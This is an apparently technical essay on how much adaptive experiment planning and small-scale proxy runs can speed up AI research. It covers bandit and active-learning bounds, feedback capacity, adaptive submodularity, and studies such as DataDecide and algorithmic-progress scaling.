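Two extreme cases show how much the value of adapting can vary. In the first, the benefits of 1,000 candidates are evenly spaced, each a step $g$ below the one before. An even split has to give every candidate enough runs to separate the top two, so its cost is proportional to $1000/g^2$. An adaptive experimenter needs only a quarter as many runs on a candidate two steps down, a ninth as many at three steps, and so on. The cost is then proportional to

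$$\frac{1}{g^2}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots\Big)\approx\frac{1.64}{g^2}$$

which is about 600 times smaller. Garivier and Kaufmann's exact formula, which also counts the runs on the best candidate, gives a factor of about 430 when the error rate has to be very low.

If an adaptive plan runs every candidate at least once, it can reduce the total number of runs by at most a factor equal to the number of runs the even split gives each candidate. A 600-fold saving therefore requires an even split with at least 600 runs per candidate. A laboratory that would otherwise run each idea only two or ten times can save at most twofold or tenfold.

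In the second case, one candidate is better than each of the other 999 by $\Delta$, so those 999 are equally hard to rule out. The best division gives the better candidate about 3% of all the runs and splits the rest equally among the others. In the limit of very low error rates, this reduces the total number of runs by a factor of only 1.9.

The saving is somewhat larger at more ordinary error rates, because an even split needs extra runs to allow for lucky results. Among 999 useless candidates, the luckiest will measure more than three standard deviations too high, so every candidate needs enough runs to make an error of that size harmless. An adaptive experimenter can retest only the lucky ones, which saves at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a gap of 1 and the example's noise, an even split takes about 100,000 runs to be right 95% of the time,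 and any procedure with that guarantee needs at least about 22,500, so adapting could save at most a factor of 4.4.

The same skill at allocating runs could therefore be worth a factor of several hundred in one field and less than five in another. Its value for AI research depends on the distribution of gaps, that is, on whether most ideas are plainly bad or most make no difference.

### Rare good ideas

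Many researchers would say that the second case is closer to their experience, except that there is usually more than one good idea to find. Suppose a share $a$ of all ideas is better than the rest by $\Delta$, and any one of them would do. An experimenter who draws ideas at random has to go through about $1/a$ of them to meet a good one, and needs on the order of $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs to judge each. The total is

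$$T\ \approx\ \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\cdot\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

up to a constant. Zhao and colleagues list a lower bound of the same form, which also holds for fixed budgets, and show that their bracketing method matches it apart from logarithmic factors.

So no way of allocating the runs can avoid the factor $1/a$. This factor can fall only if the experimenter starts with a better pool, by proposing better ideas or filtering them before any run. Doubling the share of good ideas halves the number of runs. Halving the noise's standard deviation, or finding ideas that are twice as good, cuts the number of runs to a quarter.

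A published example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An AI agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes, keeps the edit if the result improves and undoes it otherwise. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%, an average of about half a percent each. The blog Garry's List reports 276 experiments with 29 changes kept, on a larger set-up with eight H100 chips. The two counts may come from different stages of the same project.

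Some of the kept changes may be due to luck. Even if no edit had any effect, noise would occasionally produce a new best score when the agent compared each score with the last one it kept. The chance that the $n$-th of $n$ equally good attempts is the best so far is $1/n$. Adding up these chances gives about 6 false improvements in 700 experiments and about 5 in 276. The actual counts of 20 and 29 are well above that, and the gain on the larger model is evidence that the 20 changes work as a group, though not that each one does.

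The first count is 35 experiments per improvement. If the noise was small enough for one short run to show whether an edit helped, about 3% of the agent's ideas were good and it was already using the minimum of $1/a$ runs per success. A better rule for allocating runs would then have gained almost nothing, whereas an agent with twice the share of good ideas would have needed half as many experiments. If the noise was large, the agent probably rejected many small improvements after one unlucky run, and retesting the near misses might have helped. Running the unmodified code with about 20 different seeds would show which case is closer to the truth and take less than two hours on one chip.

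### Candidates that inform about each other

We have assumed so far that a run on one change reveals nothing about the others, but real candidates often overlap. If a learning rate of 0.003 works well, 0.004 probably does too. One standard way to use this overlap is a Gaussian process, a prior under which all the benefits are jointly normal and similar candidates have highly correlated benefits. Every run then updates the estimates for the whole pool. A common rule for choosing the next run is to add a multiple of each candidate's posterior standard deviation to its posterior mean and test the candidate with the highest total. This favors candidates that look good and candidates we know little about.

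How fast such a search can go depends on how much there is to learn. The usual measure is the maximum information gain, the most nats that any $T$ runs could provide about all the benefits together:

$$\gamma_T=\max_{T\text{ runs}}\ \tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(I+\sigma^{-2}\Sigma\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the prior covariance matrix of the benefits tested in those runs. Srinivas and colleagues proved in 2010 that, over $T$ runs, the average gap between the tested candidates and the best one shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If $\gamma_T$ grows slowly, the search soon has little left to learn.

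In the thousand-change example, the benefits are independent, and two runs of each change provide 203 nats in total. Suppose instead that each benefit is a weighted sum of ten hidden factors, with known weights spread evenly over the factors. The same 2,000 runs would then provide only about 20 nats, because there are just ten unknown numbers. But they would cut the variance of each benefit from 1 to 0.02, whereas independent benefits would leave it at 2/3. Splitting the runs equally, without adapting to early results, would find a change very close to the best in the pool. Knowing how candidates resemble each other can therefore help more than choosing well which to test next, as long as the assumed resemblance is real.

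The benefit of similarity shrinks quickly as the number of independent settings grows. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher proved lower bounds for this in 2017 by considering a flat landscape with one small bump at an unknown location. Suppose the bump covers a tenth of the range of each setting. It could then be in about 10 places with one setting, 1,000 with three and a million with six. A run that misses the bump shows only that it isn't there. This is the problem of rare good ideas again, with $a=10^{-d}$ for $d$ settings, and the number of runs needed grows accordingly.

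Smoothness limits how narrow a bump of a given height can be, which makes the search easier, but the number of runs needed still depends on the number of settings, $d$. For a standard class of functions with smoothness $\nu$, getting within $\epsilon$ of the best value takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-(2+d/\nu)}$ runs in the worst case. With $\nu=2.5$, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the runs by 16 for five settings and by 64 for ten. When the gap between two given candidates is halved, telling them apart takes only four times as many runs.

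These are worst cases for both adaptive and fixed designs. A training recipe may have dozens of settings, of which only three or four matter much. An experimenter who knows which ones matter only has to search three or four dimensions, rather than possibly all of them.

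## Check how much adaptive planning can add in general

The two-round plan for the thousand-change example is about as simple as an adaptive plan can be, and it gets 2.76 with its best cut-off. Perfect information would get 3.24, so even the best possible adaptive plan for all 2,000 runs could do at most 17% better. Other problems leave much more room for planning. Most of the theorems on how much adaptive planning can add come from communication theory, signal processing and machine learning, and each holds only under conditions that a research problem may not meet.

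### Feedback and capacity

In communication theory, a sender transmits a message through a noisy channel one symbol at a time. The channel's capacity is the most bits per symbol it can carry with errors kept as rare as desired. A sender with feedback sees what arrived before choosing the next symbol. A channel is memoryless if its noise is independent from symbol to symbol. According to *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability*, Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel.

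An adaptive experimenter resembles a sender with feedback. The truth is the message, the choice of runs is the code, and the results are the received signal. A yes/no test that is wrong 20% of the time has a capacity of 0.28 bits, so naming one of 1,000 equally likely candidates with near certainty takes at least about 36 such tests, whether or not the experimenter adapts.

Feedback can still reduce errors and give faster answers. Suppose an experimenter repeats the 80% accurate test on a single hypothesis, starting from even odds, and wants an error rate of 0.1%. If the number of tests is fixed in advance and the majority result decides, the experimenter needs 21 tests. Stopping as soon as one answer leads by five gives the same error rate with an average of 8.3 tests, because the evidence is often lopsided early on. As the permitted error rate approaches zero, the ratio of the fixed number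 of tests to this average approaches 3.7.

In 1976 Marat Burnashev found the general formula. To identify one of $M$ equally likely messages with error rate $P_e$, a sender with feedback needs on average about

$$\frac{\log_2 M}{C}+\frac{\log_2(1/P_e)}{C_1}$$

symbols, where $C$ is the capacity and $C_1$ is the most evidence, in bits, that one symbol can give for one input over another. For the 20% error rate, $C_1$ is 1.2 bits. Picking one of 1,000 candidates with an error rate of 0.1% then takes about 36 + 8 = 44 tests. Feedback helps only with the 8, the price of being sure.

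The gain from adaptive planning depends on being free to choose when to stop. *On The Reliability Function of Discrete Memoryless Multiple-Access Channel with Feedback* (2018) cites results by Dobrushin and Haroutunian that, for symmetric channels and a number of symbols fixed in advance, feedback doesn't make the probability of error fall any faster as that number grows, at least at rates near capacity. A laboratory with a fixed total budget can still benefit, because it can use the runs it saves on an easy question for a hard one. The paper also notes that Shannon's theorem doesn't extend to several senders sharing a channel, where feedback can increase capacity.

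Crashed runs are an especially favorable case for adaptive planning. Suppose a fifth of all runs crash and the rest return exact results. A laboratory that repeats only the crashed runs needs 1,250 runs on average to get a result for each of 1,000 changes. If it scheduled every run in advance, with one change per run, it would need seven copies of each, or 7,000 runs, for a 95% chance of getting every result. *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability* notes that, for the equivalent communication channel, this kind of repetition reaches capacity with no errors and the smallest possible delay.

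### What a sender can do and an experimenter can't

Unlike a sender, who knows the message and can encode it in any way, an experimenter doesn't know the truth and can only choose questions. Shannon's limit on bits per run applies to both, but an experimenter with a fixed design may fall far short of it, and adapting the design can recover that shortfall.

How much adaptive planning helps depends on which tests are available, even when each test gives at most 1 bit. Suppose training is stable up to some learning rate, and this limit could lie in any of 1,000 positions along a scale. A test at any of the 999 boundaries between positions shows, without noise, whether the limit is higher or lower. Bisection finds the limit in ten tests. A fixed plan needs all 999, about 100 times as many, because leaving one out would make two neighboring positions indistinguishable. But if the experimenter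 could ask any yes/no question, they could number the positions in binary and ask for each digit. Ten fixed questions would then be enough, and adapting would not reduce that number.

This explains why adapting helps some designs more than others in the thousand-change example. With one change per run, adapting raises the benefit of the pick from 2.32 to 2.76. With combined runs and benefits that add up, a fixed design already gets 3.23, so adapting can add less than 1%. An experimenter who can test many changes in one run therefore doesn't need most of the skill of sequential planning.

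Adaptive planning often needs only a few rounds. Bisection narrows 1,000 positions to one in ten rounds of one test each, which is slow if each test takes a week. Testing 31 evenly spaced points and then 31 more within the right gap does the same in two rounds. This takes 62 tests, about six times as many as bisection but only a sixteenth as many as the fixed plan.

### Weak effects among many candidates

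*On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) proves that adapting does not, in general, help most when only a few candidates matter. The paper calls the opposite belief a folk theorem. Many researchers would expect it to hold because a fixed design wastes most of its effort on the other candidates.

They consider $n$ unknown numbers, of which at most $k$ differ from zero. Each of $m$ measurements returns a weighted sum of the numbers plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The experimenter may choose any weights, but their squares can add up to at most 1, so a measurement that covers more numbers is less sensitive to each. For fixed designs, the worst-case average squared error is at least a constant times

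$$\frac{k}{m}\,\sigma^2\log\frac{n}{k}$$

and known methods come close to this. For adaptive designs, Arias-Castro and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\frac{1}{33}\frac{k}{m}\sigma^2$, with 1/7 in place of 1/33 when $k$ is large. Apart from constants, adapting can therefore remove only the logarithm. With 1,000 numbers and ten that matter, the logarithm is 4.6. An experimenter might have hoped for more by using half the measurements to find the ten and the other half to measure them. If the search always succeeded, the error would be $\frac{2k}{n}\frac{k}{m}\sigma^2$, smaller by a further factor of 50.

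The search fails when effects are weak. If each number has a chance $k/n$ of being $\mu$ and is otherwise zero, the expected number of mistakes in saying which ones matter is at least

$$k\left(1-\frac{\mu}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right)$$

whatever the experimenter does. This applies directly to a variant of the thousand-change example, because testing one change per run is one of the permitted choices of weights. Suppose about ten of the 1,000 changes have a benefit of 1 and the rest have none. With 2,000 runs and the usual noise, the best possible adaptive plan still makes at least 6.5 mistakes on average, counting both missed changes and false discoveries. Declaring every change useless without a single run would make ten. If the good changes have a benefit of 2, the minimum falls to 2.9.

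The proof adds up the squared weights, which total 2,000 over the whole budget, or an average of two per change. If a change has a benefit of 1, each unit of squared weight provides only an eighth of a nat of evidence. The experimenter has to find the good changes before giving them more than their share of the weight, and finding them uses up the budget. The bound doesn't apply to combined runs because they apply every change at full strength, so the squared weights in each run add up to far more than 1.

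Adapting can greatly reduce the error only when the effect is larger than about $\sigma\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a constant. Arias-Castro and colleagues simulated 512 numbers, only one of them nonzero, and used half of 128 measurements to locate it and half to estimate its value. For weak signals, the error was comparable to that of a fixed design. Once the signal passed a threshold, the error fell rapidly towards the level achievable with 64 measurements when the location is known from the start. That level is 256 times lower than the error of a fixed design with evenly spread weights, even if the location is revealed after the measurements.

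Adapting helped much less with finding the signal. In another simulation, fixed measurements and two adaptive methods needed nearly the same signal strength to locate the nonzero number, though bisection had a slight advantage. The large gain came from measuring the number precisely after locating it.

In the original thousand-change example, the dividing line is a benefit of 1.41. About 79 of the changes exceed it, which is consistent with the two-round plan doing well there. A laboratory whose best ideas all fall below its own dividing line should try to reduce noise or combine runs before it looks for a better planner.

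Where adapting does help, simple procedures may already get most of the gain. For example, a procedure by Haupt, Castro and Nowak measures every candidate roughly, drops those with negative results and repeats this on the rest. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) shows that this procedure is essentially optimal for estimating sparse signals when the problem is large.

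### Noise near the answer

Machine learning researchers study threshold search as part of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labeled. A passive learner gets labels for randomly chosen examples. Both aim for a rule whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best available rule. Without noise, learning a threshold this accurately takes about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ labels with active learning and about $1/\epsilon$ with passive learning. For $\epsilon=0.001$, active learning needs about 10 labels and passive learning about 1,000.

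Now suppose even the best rule disagrees with a share $v$ of the labels. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, give a lower bound of order $v^2/\epsilon^2$ for any active learner in the worst case. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) sets the standard upper bound for active learning beside a lower bound of order $v/\epsilon^2$ for passive learning. For thresholds with $\epsilon=0.001$, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the requirements are roughly:

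| Noise rate $v$ | Active learning | Passive learning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 110 | 11,000 | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 90,000 | 300,000 | 3 times |

A noise rate of 10% multiplies the active learner's requirement by a thousand. In the worst case, all the noise is in one region. Suppose this region contains a share $2v$ of all examples, and each label there is right with probability only $\tfrac12+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is small. The best rule is then wrong about half the time in the region, which gives an overall error rate of about $v$. Choosing the wrong answer for the region adds $4v\gamma$ to the error rate, which equals $\epsilon$ when $\gamma=\epsilon/4v$. Detecting a bias that small takes on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ labels, hence $v^2/\epsilon^2$. The active learner can take all its labels from this region,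 but only a share $2v$ of the passive learner's labels fall there, so the passive learner needs about $1/2v$ times as many.

The large savings remain if the required accuracy is no finer than the noise rate, because the term $v^2/\epsilon^2$ is then at most about 1 and the logarithm dominates. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) reports that the first general method for noisy labels achieves an exponential saving for thresholds in this regime.

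Noise that is equally strong everywhere does little harm either. If every test of the learning-rate limit is wrong 20% of the time, independently, the experimenter can repeat each bisection step until one answer has come up four more times than the other. Ten steps then take about 66 tests, with less than a 4% chance of ending in the wrong place. A fixed plan would need several tests at each of the 999 boundaries.

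In practice the noise is probably somewhere in between. A learning rate far above the limit always ruins the run, but one just above it does so only slightly more often than one just below. Suppose the chance of failure rises steadily through one half at the limit. At a distance $\delta$ from the limit, it then differs from one half by an amount proportional to $\delta$, so an adaptive experimenter needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ tests to place the limit within $\delta$. If the experimenter doesn't know the shape of the curve, only tests near the limit help to locate it. A fixed plan places only a share $\delta$ of its tests there, so it needs on the order of $1/\delta^3$ tests. For an accuracy of 3% of the range, that is about 1,100 tests for the adaptive experimenter and 37,000 for the fixed plan, again ignoring constants. Hanneke and Yang prove a matching rate for adaptive learners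 in this case, and find that under this kind of noise active learning always has the advantage once the required accuracy is high enough.

Even without noise, the saving depends on what the experimenter is looking for. Suppose a setting works only inside a window whose position and width are unknown. As with the narrow bump in the previous section, the worst case then takes about $1/\epsilon$ tests with or without adapting. Hanneke and Yang measure this difficulty with the star number, the largest number of test points for which there is a baseline hypothesis and, for each point, an alternative that differs from the baseline at only that point among them. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for windows that can have any width. If the window covers at least a tenth of the range, the star number is between 20 and 22. Nine evenly spaced tests are then certain to hit the window,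 and 14 more locate both edges to within a thousandth of the range, for a total of 23 tests instead of the roughly 1,000 needed without a minimum width.

### Picking the best next run

If adapting helps, the simplest way to do it is greedily, by always picking the run with the highest expected gain given the results so far. Rainforth and colleagues describe this as the traditional approach in Bayesian adaptive design. A better planner would also consider which later runs each result would make possible. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a condition under which this foresight can't add much.

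Let $\Delta(r\mid\psi)$ be the expected gain from run $r$ after results $\psi$. The objective is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(r\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(r\mid\psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains all the results in $\psi$ and possibly more. A given run then never becomes more valuable as results come in. If expected gains are also never negative, greedy choice with $\ell$ runs achieves at least a share $1-e^{-\ell/k}$ of what the best possible plan achieves with $k$ runs. For equal budgets the share is 63%, so the best plan is at most 1.58 times as good.

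The proof compares the greedy plan with the best plan at each step. From any point, the best planner's next $k$ runs can gain at most $k$ times what the best single run would gain now, since no run's value can rise later. Each greedy run therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best plan. After $k$ runs, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the gap is left, which is never more than $1/e$, or about 37%.

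Greedy choice is guaranteed 86% of the best plan's value with twice that plan's budget, and 95% with three times the budget. With equal budgets, an experimenter who judges runs badly is guaranteed at least 39%, as long as every run they pick has at least half the expected gain of the best one available. Judging the next run accurately raises the guarantee to 63%. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than that in general, under the standard computer science assumption that P and NP differ. Even an AI system with a great deal of thinking time can't exceed this limit on every problem.

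Golovin and Krause also report that when an experimenter places sensors that fail independently, the best fixed plan gets at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive one. But when the goal is to reach a target with as few tests as possible, the best fixed plan can need on the order of $n/\log n$ times as many tests as the best adaptive one, as in threshold search. Adaptive submodularity also holds in threshold search, so it limits the gain from planning ahead but not the gain from adapting.

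### Two runs that are useless alone

Information about all the benefits together meets the condition if results are independent given those benefits. In the thousand-change example, gathering this information greedily means always running the change with the fewest runs so far. This leads to the equal split, which collects the most information possible but gets only 1.87. The laboratory wants to know which change to adopt, and the value of a run for this narrower question can rise as results come in.

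Suppose a change to the training code helps only if exactly one of two parts of the code already applies a certain correction. Adopting the change gains 1 if it helps and loses 1 if it doesn't. Each part independently has a 50% chance of applying the correction, and one run can check one part without error. After checking either part, the chance that the change helps is still 50%, so a single check provides zero bits of information about whether to adopt it and has no value on its own. Checking both parts shows whether the change helps, which is worth 0.5 on average.

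Suppose we add a quick trial of the change that gives the right verdict 60% of the time. It provides 0.03 bits and is worth 0.1, so greedy choice prefers it to either check. With a budget of two runs, an experimenter who maximizes information about the decision spends both on trials, and the pair is still worth only 0.1. Planning two runs ahead gains five times as much. If the trial were right only 51% of the time, the factor would be 50, and it grows without limit as the trial's accuracy approaches 50%. If there are ten parts and the change helps only when an odd number of them apply the correction, even nine checks reveal nothing about whether it helps.

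Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, explain when this can happen. Greedy information gain is near-optimal if the answer to the question determines every test result, or if results are noisy but independent given the answer. It can be arbitrarily bad if results depend on each other even when the answer is known. In the example, once someone knows the change helps, checking one part reveals the state of the other.

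Choosing tests to learn as much as possible about everything can waste many of them. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example that amounts to a fault with 1,000 equally likely causes, of which only the last would change the decision. Each test checks one cause. Testing the last cause is enough to decide, but a rule that tries to eliminate as many causes as possible rates all the tests equally, so it may run about 500 others first.

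Golovin and colleagues keep the greedy rule but change what it maximizes. They list all pairs of hypotheses that call for different decisions, weight each pair by the product of its probabilities, and pick the test that eliminates the most weight. In the example with two parts, there are four such pairs and checking either part eliminates three of them, so the eliminated weight measures progress that the bits gained about the decision don't. Golovin and colleagues prove that this objective is adaptive submodular for noise-free tests. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the obvious extension to noisy tests scores a pure coin toss at 0.18 and an error-free, informative test at only 0.112. Chen and colleagues correct this by subtracting the score that an uninformative test would get.

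An experimenter who plans only one run ahead can thus do almost as well as one who plans many runs ahead, given a good sense of which distinctions matter. Where no such shortsighted rule works well, planning further ahead can help a lot in principle but may be too hard to compute. Golovin and Krause construct treasure-hunt problems in which groups of results encode the treasure's location in a complicated way. No efficient algorithm can come close to the best plan on these problems, even with a much larger budget, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

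### A checklist for a research problem

| Feature to check | Adaptive skill is worth much | Adaptive skill is worth little |
|---|---|---|
| What one run can test | One candidate or one setting | Many candidates at once, with effects that add up |
| Gaps between candidates | Most are clearly bad after a few runs | Most are almost equally good |
| Effect sizes | Well above $\sigma\sqrt{n/m}$, so leads show early | Below it, so the budget runs out during the search |
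| What a failed run reveals | It rules out a large part of the range | It rules out only the point tested |
| Noise close to the answer | About the same as elsewhere | Results turn into coin flips |
| Goal | Reach a target with the fewest runs | Get the most from a fixed budget when returns diminish |
| Value of runs in combination | Some pay off only together, and someone can tell which | Each run's value falls as results come in, so greedy choice does well |
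| Turnaround | At least two or three rounds fit into the schedule | All runs have to start at once |

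## Use small runs to predict large ones

In the thousand-change example, every run measured a change's benefit at the size where the laboratory will use it. Most laboratories don't have enough compute for that, so they test most changes in proxy runs on small models and then adopt the winners in models that take far more compute to train. Hyperband's early rounds are also proxies, because they judge a candidate by the start of its training. A change may really help the small model and do nothing for the large one, so a proxy run can mislead however many seeds the laboratory uses.

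### The ceiling on proxy runs

Suppose each change has two true benefits, $b$ in the large model and $p$ in the small one, each measured in units of its own standard deviation. The proxy correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between $p$ and $b$ across the candidates. If the two are jointly normal, then

$$\mathbb{E}[b\mid p]=\rho\,p$$

An experimenter who knew every $p$ exactly would adopt the change with the highest $p$. Among 1,000 changes, the highest $p$ averages 3.24, so the expected benefit in the large model is $3.24\rho$. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, this is 1.62, half the expected benefit from perfect information about the large model.

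This ceiling is the value of perfect information about $p$, so no set of proxy runs can exceed it as long as their results depend on $b$ only through $p$. Noise lowers the value further, multiplying it by the square root of the reliability. With two proxy runs per change and the usual noise, the laboratory's pick would be worth only 0.94.

Testing a change $n$ times at full size gives a reliability of $n/(n+4)$ in this example. Knowing $p$ exactly is worth the same when $\rho^2$ equals that reliability, so even a perfectly measured proxy can replace at most $n=4\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$ full-size runs per change.

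| Proxy correlation | Most that proxy runs can gain | Equivalent full-size runs per change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 3.08 | 37 |

Proxies are still attractive because they use little compute. If a proxy run uses a hundredth of the compute of a full-size one, the laboratory can replace its 2,000 runs with 200 proxy runs of each change. That removes nearly all the noise and gains $3.21\rho$. This is better than the equal split of full-size runs (1.87) if the correlation $\rho$ is above 0.58, but better than the two-round plan (2.76) only if $\rho$ is above 0.86.

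A mediocre proxy is more useful for filtering changes than for making the final choice. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the laboratory spends a tenth of its budget on 20 proxy runs of each change, then gives the 50 that score best 36 full-size runs each. Its pick is then worth about 2.85, slightly more than the two-round plan gets without proxies and far above 1.62, the ceiling for a laboratory that makes its final choice from proxy runs alone. With a correlation of 0.8, the same plan gains about 3.0.

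### A better proxy or more tests

Drug companies face the same problem, since they test molecules on proteins, cells and animals to predict what will work in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tried to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while research tools became vastly cheaper and faster. It uses the term "predictive validity" for the proxy correlation, meaning the correlation between a test's results and the outcome that matters, with samples large enough for noise to be negligible.

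In Scannell and Bosley's model, test results and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, and a company takes forward every candidate that scores above a threshold. A company that can test more candidates can set a higher threshold. They calculated what share of the candidates taken forward would succeed. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between test results and outcomes by 0.1 often improves that share more than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation is very low, even testing a thousand times as many candidates improves the share only a little.

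The thousand-change example gives similar figures for the average benefit of the pick if the laboratory knows every $p$ exactly. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected benefit by 20%, and so does increasing the pool from 1,000 ideas to about 10,000. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as having about 75 times as many ideas, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 helps only as much as having about five times as many. Knowing which small experiments to trust can therefore help more than a large increase in the number of experiments, especially in a field with poor proxies.

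One good test works better than several weak ones combined. Scannell and Bosley considered a search for the top tenth of candidates in which each test also passes a tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests need 33 if all the correlations are 0.7, and three tests need 70 if they are all 0.6. The single test also has the highest share of good candidates among those it passes. Adding a second test can even lower that share if its results correlate strongly with the first test's but only weakly with the real outcome.

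A laboratory that tests changes at 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters could mistake good agreement between the first two sizes for validation, but that agreement is weak evidence of how the changes would perform in a model a thousand times larger.

A laboratory can measure the correlation with the large model directly, but doing so precisely is expensive. If 25 changes tested at both sizes show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.75, and the ceiling on what proxies can gain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.4. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 either way would take about 220 changes. The measured correlation also tends to be too low if the laboratory trains large versions only of its best small-scale results. Among the top 5% of changes by $p$, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.5 would show only about 0.2, so the laboratory might discard a useful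 filter.

### How well small models rank datasets

The largest public test of proxy runs is about choosing training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models and about 820,000 H100 hours. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also had the higher average score across the three seeds at 1 billion parameters.

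Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which corpus would be better for larger models in about 80% of pairs. Both sizes were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so each small model took only about 2% of the compute of a larger one.

For jointly normal benefits, one can convert such a percentage into a correlation. The difference between two candidates in the small model and their difference in the large model also have correlation $\rho$, and the chance that they have the same sign is

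$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 thus ranks two thirds of pairs correctly, and one that ranks 80% correctly has a correlation of about 0.81. At that correlation, the pick from 1,000 candidates would be worth 2.62. The proxy's true correlation is probably higher, since noise in the small runs causes some of the ranking errors. Heineman and colleagues' 71% agreement across 30 tasks implies a correlation of about 0.62.

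The result varies a lot by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, small models gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the billion-parameter models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, rankings were hardly better than chance until the small models used almost as much compute as the large ones.

Recording the probability of the correct answer can make a small model a better proxy, as well as making its score less noisy. On the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, small models answer almost nothing correctly, so their accuracy is useless for ranking corpora. When Magnusson and colleagues used probabilities instead, the share of pairs of corpora ranked correctly rose from about chance to 80%. On five benchmarks, they ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly using 0.01% of the target compute. The method failed on two math tests, and accuracy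 was the better predictor when the small models were close to the target size. A laboratory therefore has to choose its proxy metric separately for each task and model size.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a more elaborate method, which fits a scaling law (a curve relating performance to compute) to several small models per corpus and extrapolates it to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one small size. Unlike ranking at one size, extrapolation can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another. But it requires estimating a slope for every corpus from noisy results, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than missed crossovers do.

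These results are encouraging for small runs, but a billion-parameter model is still small. Training the largest models in the study took about $7\times10^{20}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly a twentieth of what a notable language model took in 2023. Small runs may also miss much more about changes to a model's architecture than about choices of data.

### Gains that appear only at scale

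A change's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If this factor is the same at every size, a small run can measure it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the factor is roughly the same across sizes for the improvements made to Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) since 2017. The models' performance improved with compute at almost the same rate with four of those changes as without them.

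By contrast, the gain from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with Transformers was larger at a harder performance target. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the gain from switching to an early Transformer is 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gives a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the estimated efficiency gain since LSTMs, on a logarithmic scale.

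The reason is that a Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If the reducible part of the loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $C^{-\alpha'}$ for the new one, the new method's gain is proportional to

$$C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

The study estimates that the Transformer's advantage grew about 63% a year while compute grew 4.1-fold a year. This implies that the advantage scales with compute raised to the power of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by 2.2.

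A new architecture might have an advantage that grows just as steeply with compute, but need twice as much compute as the old one at $10^{16}$ FLOP. A laboratory that tested it only at that size would reject it, no matter how many seeds it ran. Yet the new architecture would break even at about $7\times10^{16}$ FLOP and need about 60 times less compute than the old one at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, similarly concludes that a lack of compute would slow the discovery of the most valuable ideas. He bases this on a literature review and experiments on a 165-million-parameter model. Three improvements that work at every size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with gains of 10 to 50-fold or more from changes that need scale. One of his examples is multi-query attention, a way to save memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019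 and tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious at first.

Tom Davidson objects that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can run fewer experiments at the size of the largest models. His first argument works well in the imaginary case above. A second test at $10^{17}$ FLOP would show a gain of 1.1 instead of a loss of a half, and the trend between the two sizes would be a strong reason to continue. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many such trends. If he is right, laboratories need medium-sized experiments more than full-size ones.

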